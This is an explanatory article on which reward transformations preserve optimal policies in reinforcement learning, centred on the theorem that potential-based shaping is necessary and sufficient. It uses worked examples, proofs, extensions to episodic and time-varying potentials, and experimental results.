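# Which changes to a reward function preserve optimal policies under every transition function, and why potential shaping is necessary

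## What does it mean for two rewards to ask for the same behaviour in every environment?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns from a numerical signal called the reward. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the agent tries to collect the largest total it can over time. Different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a much larger family of changes that preserve the best behaviour, now called potential shaping. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, adding any other term can make the agent's best behaviour worse under the original reward function.

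### A delivery robot with three states

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function τ(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to each such transition. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

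Suppose a robot is always in one of three places: the Depot, where it starts, the Store, or the Office. It has two actions. "Deliver" takes it to the Office, where it then stays. "Shuttle" takes it from the Depot to the Store, or from the Store back to the Depot. Reaching the Office from the Depot gives a reward of 4, and reaching it from the Store gives 10, because the robot then arrives with a parcel. Every other transition gives 0. Let the discount factor γ be ½, which is lower than in most practical tasks but keeps the arithmetic short.

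The return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. This example needs only three. The direct policy is to deliver straight from the Depot, which gives a return of 4. The fetching policy is to shuttle to the Store, which earns nothing, and then deliver for 10, which gives a return of 5 after discounting. The looping policy is to shuttle forever, which gives a return of 0.

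The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once in s and following π after that:

Q^π(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')], summing over next states s'.

V\* and Q\* are the same quantities for the best possible policy. For the robot, V\* is 0 in the Office, 10 in the Store and 5 in the Depot. At the Depot, Q\* is 4 for delivering and 5 for shuttling. At the Store, it is 10 for delivering and 2.5 for shuttling, because shuttling leads back to the Depot, whose value of 5 is discounted by one step. A policy is optimal if it takes only actions with the highest Q\* in every state, so the optimal policy here is the fetching policy.

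### The same reward on icy ground

None of the payments above mentions how the ground behaves. Now let the road out of the Store ice over, so that "deliver" gets the robot from the Store to the Office only half the time and otherwise leaves it in the Store. The reward function stays exactly as it was. The value v of delivering from the Store now satisfies

v = ½ × 10 + ½ × (0 + ½v),

which gives v = 6.67. Seen from the Depot, one step earlier, the fetching policy is worth 3.33. Delivering directly is still worth 4, so the optimal action at the Depot has changed. A reward function settles what counts as a good outcome, and only together with a transition function does it settle what to do.

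The icy case also shows why the definition of "optimal" covers every state. A robot that delivers directly from the Depot never visits the Store, so its return from the Depot is 4 whatever its policy prescribes at the Store. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can have the highest possible expected return and still prescribe bad actions in states it never reaches, and they do not count such a policy as optimal. This matters when dynamics vary, because the robot may visit a state in one environment that it never reaches in another.

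### Three things "equivalent" can mean

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies under one transition function but different ones under another. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 for driving from the Depot to the Store and checks its effect on dry ground. The fetching policy's value rises from 5 to 10 there, and the policy stays optimal. On ice, its value rises from 3.33 to 8.33 and exceeds that of the direct policy, which was optimal there before the bonus.

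A stricter test is whether two rewards give the same policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return. The bonus changes this ordering even on dry ground. The original order, from best to worst, is fetching, delivering directly, looping. With the bonus, looping yields 5 on every second step, for a return of 6.67, which beats delivering directly. As Skalse and Abate note, two rewards with the same ordering in an environment must have the same optimal policies there, but rewards with the same optimal policies can order the other policies differently. This difference matters because a learning agent follows suboptimal policies for most of its training and often ends with one.

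Two rewards can rank every policy the same way in one environment and still disagree in another. Instead of the bonus, suppose the designer gives a reward of 4 whenever the robot tries to leave the Store and stays put. On dry ground this never happens, so every policy keeps its return and the ranking doesn't change. On ice it happens half the time, which raises the fetching policy's return to 4.67 and changes which policy is optimal.

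What a cautious designer would like is for the two rewards to have the same optimal policies under every transition function. That is the requirement in the 1999 theorem, and neither the bonus nor the payment for staying put meets it. (One can also ask for the same ordering under every transition function, which is stricter again.)

### Positive scaling and potential shaping

Positive scaling multiplies the reward by one positive constant λ:

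R'(s,a,s') = λR(s,a,s').

Every return grows by the same factor, so no comparison between policies changes under any dynamics.

Potential shaping starts from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds a discounted difference:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential can be any function of the state, but it must be bounded if there are infinitely many states. The γ in the formula must be the problem's discount factor.

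Take Φ = 10 at the Store and 0 elsewhere. Driving from the Depot to the Store now adds ½ × 10 = 5 to the reward, the same bonus as before. But leaving the Store in either direction reduces the reward by 10, and slipping and staying there reduces it by 10 − 5 = 5. The table gives the expected returns from the Depot under each version of the reward, rounded to two decimals. The looping policy never uses the icy stretch, so its return is the same in both conditions.

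| Reward | Fetching, dry | Direct, dry | Looping | Fetching, icy | Direct, icy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Bonus of 5, Depot to Store | 10 | 4 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 4 |
| Payment of 4 for staying in the Store | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Original doubled | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.67 | 8 |
| Shaped, Φ(Store) = 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |

The shaped row matches the original because Φ is 0 at the Depot. If Φ had another value there, every return from the Depot would shift by the same amount, so their order would not change. The next section proves this in general.

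The individual rewards, though, are different. At the Depot, the immediate rewards were 4 for delivering and 0 for shuttling. After shaping they are 4 and 5, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose to shuttle. That is the right choice on dry ground but the wrong one on ice, where the agent has to learn about the later deductions to find the right action. A bad potential can therefore make learning harder, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

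Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding the same constant c to the reward for every transition is potential shaping with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in all states. They combine scaling and shaping into one formula, R' = λR + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with λ > 0, and treat any two rewards related this way as equivalent. Such rewards have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all starting distributions, provided the states, actions and discount factor stay fixed.

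### The 1999 theorem

Let F(s,a,s') be a shaping term, that is, a function someone adds to the reward. The theorem has two directions.

- Sufficiency: if F is a discounted difference of potentials, then R + F has the same optimal policies as R, for every reward R and every transition function.
- Necessity: if F is anything else, then there is some reward R and some transition function under which adding F changes which policies are optimal.

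Gleave and colleagues give a strong form of the necessity half, in which no policy is optimal under both R and R + F for that reward and those dynamics. An agent that learned perfectly from R + F would therefore always end with a policy that is suboptimal under R.

The words "some reward" matter because the necessity half concerns a fixed term F that must preserve optimal policies whatever reward it is added to. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) defines a term as "optimality-preserving" only if adding it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for *any* reward function. The theorem does not show that two particular rewards with the same optimal policies in every environment must differ by potential shaping.

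Doubling R means adding the term F = R, which for the robot is not a difference of potentials. Adding F preserves the optimal policies when the reward is R, but not when it is −½R. That reward penalises deliveries and makes looping the best policy on dry ground, and adding R turns it into ½R, which makes fetching best again. So positive scaling is consistent with the necessity half, because scaling adds a different term to each reward.

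### Who needs such a guarantee

Ng and colleagues had the designers of reward functions in mind. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to reach it. Designers therefore add extra rewards to guide the agent, a practice known as reward shaping, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) give a football example, in which a robot with a bonus for getting the ball vibrates against it, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

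Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of states with no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If we add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 while a step back still gives −1, so the agent can gain 1 from each round trip, without limit. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row also add 3 for each step forward, but they subtract 3 for each step back. A round trip then totals −2, as it did in the original problem.

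Such a designer usually cannot write down the transition function, which is a large part of why the agent has to learn at all. The guarantee must therefore cover every transition function, since one that held only for known dynamics would be of little use. The potentials should also speed up learning. In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues considered a grid world in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8. As the potential, they used an estimate of each state's value, equal to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They reported that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

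Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning, and compares twelve families of methods for adjusting rewards during training. Some designers now use a model to generate the shaping rewards. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps to the potential form, so the optimal policies stay the same even if the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) deals with rewards that a language model writes freely, including penalties for stagnation. It claims no guarantee for these rewards and warns that bonuses given at every step can favour prolonging a task that ought to end. A shaping reward that falls outside the theorem may still be harmless in a particular task,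 but someone has to check.

Someone who starts without a reward function also needs a guarantee. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, often to use it in another environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) addresses this use because a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly may stop producing good behaviour when the dynamics change. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

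More demonstrations from the same MDP may not help. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed MDP narrow the reward down only to a set of candidates specific to that MDP, at least when the expert's choices are partly random, as such analyses usually assume. Reward learning also differs from the problem in the 1999 theorem, because it involves comparing two particular rewards, the user's and the learned one, rather than finding an added term that is safe for every possible reward.

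## Why does adding a difference of potentials never change which policies are optimal?

When an agent moves from s to s', potential shaping adds γΦ(s') for arriving and subtracts Φ(s) for leaving. When the agent leaves s' one step later, shaping subtracts Φ(s') with one more factor of γ, which cancels the γΦ(s') added on arrival, no matter where the agent goes next. Two short proofs make this argument precise.

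### Adding up the terms along a trajectory

The discounted shaping terms for the first three steps of a trajectory are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The amount γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. After T steps the same cancellation, which mathematicians call telescoping, leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

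Suppose that the trajectory never ends, that γ is less than 1 and that the potential is bounded, meaning that its size never exceeds some fixed number. Then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the return under the shaped reward is

G' = G − Φ(s₀).

No probabilities have entered the argument so far. The equation holds for every single trajectory, likely or not. The transition function and the policy determine only how probable each trajectory is, and the expected return is an average over trajectories with those probabilities. If every number in an average falls by Φ(s₀), so does the average. Therefore

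V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy π, every state s and every transition function. The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts, as Jenner and colleagues point out, so the subtraction cannot favour one policy over another.

This argument proves more than the theorem requires. It shows that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies and the difference in value between any two. If a policy falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward, it also falls 0.1 short under the original reward. Ng and colleagues remark that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies. The argument also covers agents that remember the past or see only part of the state, since it does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

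### The same result from the Bellman equation

The other proof works with action values. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later:

Q\*(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ max Q\*(s',a')],

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again:

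Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The function Q\* − Φ appears on the left, and again on the right inside the maximum. So Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. For γ below 1 that equation has only one bounded solution, which gives

Q'\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s).

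The transition function could affect this argument only at the step that moves Φ(s) inside the sum. That step requires the probabilities τ(s'|s,a) to add up to 1, which they do under any dynamics. Moving Φ(s') inside the maximum requires only that the potential does not depend on the action.

Within a given state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. For the delivery robot on dry ground, Q\* at the Store was 10 for delivering and 2.5 for shuttling. With a potential of 10 at the Store these become 0 and −7.5, and the difference is still 7.5.

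The formula also suggests V\* as a helpful potential, because setting Φ equal to V\* makes the shaped optimal value zero in every state. For the robot on dry ground, the potentials are then 5 at the Depot, 10 at the Store and 0 at the Office. The immediate shaped reward at the Depot is −1 for delivering and 0 for shuttling, and at the Store it is 0 for delivering and −7.5 for shuttling. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore chooses correctly in every state. A designer who knew V\* exactly would already have solved the problem, but Ng and colleagues concluded that a rough estimate of V\* makes a good potential.

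### Why the bicycle stops circling

The row of states from the bicycle example shows the cancellation. Each step between its four states gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. From the far end, the agent can ride straight to the goal or make any number of round trips between neighbouring states on the way. The table gives the total reward under the original reward function, with the bonus of 3 added for each forward step along the row, and with the difference of potentials added instead. The potentials rise from 0 to 9 along the row and stay at 9 at the goal.

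| Route | Original | Bonus of 3 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One extra round trip | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten extra round trips | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the bonus, longer loops also give a net gain in reward, since a loop with k steps forward and k steps back loses 2k and gains 3k. The potentials give the same hints about direction, but they raise the total reward of every completed route by exactly 9, the potential at the goal minus the potential at the start.

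Circling beside the goal earns a higher discounted return than entering it only when γ exceeds about 0.995, so a designer who tested the bonus with γ = 0.99 would not notice the problem.

### Conditions that the proof needs

Both proofs above assumed an endless trajectory, a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential. Together, these assumptions make the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanish as T grows. Without any one of them, the term may not vanish.

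When there are infinitely many states, an unbounded potential can change which policies are optimal. Take an endless corridor of rooms numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with γ = ½. In any room the agent can leave the corridor for a reward of 1 or walk to the next room for a reward of 0, so it should leave at once. Now give room n a potential of 2 × 2ⁿ and the outside a potential of 0. Walking still gives 0, because half the next room's potential equals the current room's. Leaving from room 0 now gives 1 − 2 = −1, and leaving from any later room gives even less, so the best policy is to walk forever for a total of 0. The potential doubles at each step while the discount factor halves, so the leftover term stays at 2 instead of shrinking to 0.

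Finite episodes are a more common source of trouble. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when an episode stops after N steps, the return still contains the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where the agent's actions have led it. In his example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the state that gives no reward.

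In an endless problem, the agent would stay in the worthless state and receive γ × 1000 − 1000 at every step. Those losses add up to exactly −1000 and cancel the gain. If the episode ends, the losses stop and no longer cancel it. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a trajectory ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The same state may keep its usual potential in trajectories that don't end there. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead does not work, because a misleading difference in potential can also occur one step before the end.

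This condition also limits a rule from the previous section, because adding the same constant to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in all states, and that potential is not zero at the end of an episode. Suppose γ is 0.9, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, finishing immediately gives a return of 2, while avoiding the goal forever gives 10.

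With γ = 1, sums over endless trajectories may not converge. If the robot shuttles forever between the Depot and the Store, its accumulated shaping reward alternates between 10 and 0. Ng and colleagues therefore assume for this case that there is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no more reward, and that every policy reaches it with probability 1. They also set its potential to zero, so that Q\* falls by exactly Φ(s). The bicycle's goal had a potential of 9, but this didn't change which routes were best, because there was only one place to finish and every completed route gained the same amount.

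### Potentials that change over time

Many methods learn the potential during training, so it changes while the agent is using it. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, dropped that premise and used

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. Telescoping still works, provided that the amount subtracted on leaving a state is the amount credited on entering it. The return changes by the potential of the first state at the first moment, which no action can affect.

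The time labels are easy to get wrong in a program. Suppose the robot enters the Store when its potential is 10, and the designer lowers the potential to 6 before the robot leaves. If the program subtracts 6 when the robot leaves, the robot keeps an extra reward of 2, measured from the Depot, for going to the Store. On icy ground, this raises the value of the fetching policy from 3.33 to 5.33, above the 4 for delivering directly. Subtracting 10, the potential when the robot entered, removes the extra reward.

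Some researchers had believed that an agent could not converge until the potential did. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never stabilise. Their extension to time-dependent potentials is consistent with the theorem's claim that potential shaping is necessary, because a time-dependent potential becomes an ordinary one if we count time as part of the state.

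### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions ("turn right here") and not places. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan allowed the potential to depend on both, with

F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a).

A potential that depends on the action as well as the state violates two premises of the 1999 theorem. The potential is no longer a function of the state alone, and the added term depends on the next action a', so it isn't a reward for a transition in the theorem's sense. The sum along a trajectory still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀,a₀). Because the agent chooses a₀, this remaining term can change which action is optimal.

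Action values therefore shift by different amounts within the same state. At the Depot on dry ground, delivering is worth 4 and shuttling is worth 5. If shuttling from the Depot has a potential of 3 and every other action has a potential of 0, the shaped values are 4 for delivering and 2 for shuttling. An agent that chooses the action with the higher shaped value then delivers too early. To recover the optimal policy, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a), which restores the original values of 4 and 5.

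### An attempt to convert any reward into potentials

A designer with a useful bonus may not know how to express it as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed an automatic conversion. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function Φ for the negative of the bonus, and uses the current estimate of Φ as a potential that depends on state, action and time. Once Φ has settled it satisfies

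Φ(s,a) = −B(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')],

where B is the bonus and E denotes the average over next states and actions. Rearranged, this means that the shaping term γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) equals B(s,a) on average. The agent would receive the bonus the designer wanted, in a form that appeared to be safe. Harutyunyan and colleagues reasoned that telescoping leaves only the initial estimate Φ₀, so that if Φ starts at zero no correction to the action choice is necessary.

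Their experiments seemed to show that the conversion worked. On a 20 × 20 grid, with a bonus of 1 for moving right or down towards the goal, an agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time as it found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus. An agent that received the converted bonus learned faster than one that received no bonus.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the mistake. The initial estimate is the right correction only for the agent's first action. When the agent chooses an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φ_t(s,a), the current estimate, which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

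A short calculation shows how much this matters. For a fixed policy, the settled Φ is minus the value of the bonus. Subtracting it from the original action values gives

Q'^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + (the value of the bonus from s and a under π).

The agent would have these same action values if the designer had added the bonus directly to the reward. An agent that improves its policy using these values without correction is therefore optimizing the original reward plus the bonus, which the conversion was meant to avoid.

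Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure on a 2 × 2 grid where reaching the goal gives 1 and the advice rewards moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. The earlier experiments had tested only good advice, so they could not have revealed this failure. When the agent added Φ_t back before choosing an action, it found the optimal policy. But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice pushes Φ further below zero during training, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which discourages the recommended actions.

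Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the ordinary action values and the advice separately, adds the two when it chooses an action, and reduces the weight on the advice to zero during training. This method found the optimal policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, object that the method is safe only because it removes the advice for part of the training, so the designer must balance the advice's benefits against its risks. They developed other conversions for rewards that encourage curiosity or exploration. Those rewards can depend on the agent's whole history, whereas the theorem assumes that a reward depends on a single transition. Their guarantee covers tasks that end, provided the added reward doesn't depend on the future.

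### What the guarantee leaves out

None of this determines how quickly an agent finds an optimal policy, or whether it finds one at all. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained in 2003 what a fixed potential does for an agent that keeps a table of estimated action values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, corrects an entry after each step by a fraction of the error

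r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a),

where r is the reward just received. Consider one agent that receives shaping rewards, and another that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. For the first agent, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) enters the error through the reward. For the second, the same two amounts enter through Q(s',a') and Q(s,a). If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by Φ(s).

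That difference is the same for all actions in a state. The two agents therefore behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between action values, as they do in nearly all common methods. A potential thus acts as an initial guess about the values, which experience then overwrites. Wiewiora warned that a poor guess can be expensive. When initial values are too low, an agent may need a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions before it reaches a goal even once. (The equivalence does not extend to potentials that change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved, because an initial guess cannot anticipate later changes.)

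Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in experiments whose main comparisons they registered in advance. They trained agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. The agents had to pass through a single opening, which was in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid. They learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps per episode. The researchers did 160 runs of 3 million steps each, 10 for every combination of task, view and reward.

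One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both equalled −1 at the start and 0 at terminal states. A third group of agents received a one-sided bonus, which rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize increases. The table shows the average success rate over the course of training, where 1 would mean success from the beginning.

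| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells can earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Agents with the straight-line potential, which uses the same distances, learned in most runs, so the form of the added term made the difference here.

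Among the true potentials, only the shortest-path one helped, and only with lava. Unshaped agents mostly failed with lava because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). In the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping had little to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning measurably slower.

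Shaping also made more episodes end in lava early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended that way without shaping, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential and 28.9% with the shortest-path one. The cause is Grześ's condition, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted. Because the potential is zero in the lava and negative everywhere else, stepping into lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route this reward is about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode total the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent that has barely begun to learn still responds to the immediate reward.

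Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view never learned the wall task and went round in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still. The shaping term gives an agent that stays in place γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. In these failed runs, the undiscounted return was higher for episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than for episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty and barely affects the ranking of policies. Two of ten agents still never learned, so that reward cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the agents may have been unable to estimate the shaped values from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of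 rewards during training interfered, but they tested neither idea.

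## Why does every other added reward fail in some environment?

If a shaping term F is not potential-based, meaning that no potential produces it, then there exist a transition function and a reward function R such that no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R. This is the strong form of the necessity half of the 1999 theorem, as restated by Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) in an appendix to *Robusta*, a paper on selecting the inputs of machine-learning models.

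For any added reward F that isn't potential-based, a proof only has to construct one transition function and one reward function R for which adding F fails to preserve the optimal policies. Both may depend on F, and they don't have to match the environment the designer had in mind.

The proof treats terms that depend on the action separately from terms that depend only on the two states. The discount factor γ is below 1 until the last part of this section.

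### Terms that favour one action

Suppose that F gives different amounts for two actions that lead from the same state s to the same next state s'. Call the favoured action a and the other one b, and let

Δ = F(s,a,s') − F(s,b,s') > 0.

No potential-based term can do this, because the action does not appear in γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Now choose a transition function under which every action in s leads to s' with certainty. Whatever the agent does in s, its future from s' onwards is the same, so only the immediate reward distinguishes the actions. Let R pay Δ/2 for action b in state s and nothing for anything else. Under R, action b is better than every other action in s by Δ/2. Under R + F, action a beats b by Δ − Δ/2, which is again Δ/2. Every policy that is optimal under R chooses b in s, and no policy that is optimal under R + F does, so the two sets have no policy in common. (If there are more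 than two actions, a third one may come out best after the addition, but it still isn't b.)

For example, a designer might add a reward of 1 whenever the delivery robot chooses "deliver" at the Depot, wherever it ends up. At some site, both actions might take the robot from the Depot to the Office, with an original reward of 0.5 for "shuttle", because that route uses less power, and 0 for "deliver". The robot should then choose "shuttle" under the original reward, but the addition raises the reward for "deliver" to 1, so it chooses "deliver" instead.

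### Terms that depend only on the two states

If F passes that check, we can write it as F(s,s'). We then find the only potential whose shaping term could equal F.

Telescoping supplies the method. If F came from a potential Φ, the shaping rewards along an endless trajectory from s would add up to −Φ(s). One trajectory is therefore enough to determine the potential of its first state. A convenient choice is to fix a reference state s₀, go there in one step and stay forever. The rewards from F along this trajectory add up to

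F(s,s₀) + γF(s₀,s₀) + γ²F(s₀,s₀) + … = F(s,s₀) + γF(s₀,s₀)/(1−γ).

Setting Φ(s) equal to minus this sum gives

Φ(s₀) = −F(s₀,s₀)/(1−γ),

Φ(s) = γΦ(s₀) − F(s,s₀).

No other potential can produce F. So if F differs from γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for this Φ, it isn't potential-based at all, and there must be a pair of states s₁ and s₂ where the two disagree. The size of the disagreement is the defect:

Δ = F(s₁,s₂) − [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)].

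Substituting the formula for Φ turns this into

Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₀) − F(s₁,s₀) − γF(s₀,s₀).

The first two terms are the rewards F adds when the agent goes from s₁ to s₀ by way of s₂, and the last two are the rewards F adds when the agent goes straight to s₀ and waits there for one step. Both routes take two steps and end in s₀, so the future is the same after either. The defect is therefore the extra return F gives for the detour. Jenner and colleagues call such a difference between two-step routes the curl of F, by analogy with vector calculus, where a force field with zero curl is usually the gradient of a potential.

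To turn the defect into a failure, suppose that s₀, s₁ and s₂ are three different states, and choose the following dynamics:

- In s₁, one action leads to s₀ and every other action leads to s₂.
- In s₂, every action leads to s₀.
- In s₀, every action leads back to s₀.

Any remaining states can lead to s₀ as well. Let R be Δ/2 for the step from s₁ to s₀ and 0 for every other step. Under R, the direct route is worth Δ/2 more than the detour. Under R + F, this difference becomes Δ/2 − Δ = −Δ/2. If Δ is positive, the only optimal choice in s₁ is therefore the direct route under R and the detour under R + F. If Δ is negative, the two are reversed.

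Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use the same three states and the same true reward of Δ/2 in a proof they describe as similar to the 1999 one. They consider only terms that depend on the two states, and their defect omits −γF(s₀,s₀). The omission is correct when s₀ is a terminal state where F adds nothing, but it matters in an endless problem. For example, adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping when γ is below 1, so the defect should be zero. The first three terms of Δ give c + γc − c = γc, and the fourth term, −γc, is needed to bring the total to zero.

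Lu and colleagues studied games with several players, each with a separate reward function. In these games, the analogue of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Devlin and Kudenko had shown that potential shaping preserves these equilibria. Lu and colleagues proved that other added rewards can destroy them. Their proof uses a game in which only one player's action in s₁ has any effect, which makes it essentially the three-state MDP above.

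### An example with numbers

Let γ be 0.9, and let F pay 1 for going from s₁ to s₂ and 0 for every other transition. Since F(s,s₀) is 0 for every state s, the potential Φ is 0 everywhere, and so is its shaping term. But F(s₁,s₂) is 1, so the defect is

Δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.

The proof then sets the true reward for going directly to 0.5.

| Route from s₁ to s₀ | Return under R | Return under R + F |
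|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through s₂ | 0 | 1 |

An agent that learns perfectly from R + F goes through s₂ and earns nothing that the designer cares about.

The designer could try to repair F by penalizing the agent for moving from s₂ to s₀. The detour brings no advantage only if 0.9 × F(s₂,s₀) = −1, so the penalty must be about 1.11. This removes the defect, but it also changes Φ(s₂) to 1.11 and creates new defects at other pairs. To remove those too, F must add 1 for entering s₂ from any other state, subtract 1.11 for leaving it to any other state, and subtract 0.11 for each step the agent stays there. The result is potential shaping with Φ(s₂) = 1.11. A designer who wants to keep one local bonus and preserve optimal policies in every environment must therefore adjust every transition into and out of the state the bonus rewards entering.

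### When some of the states coincide

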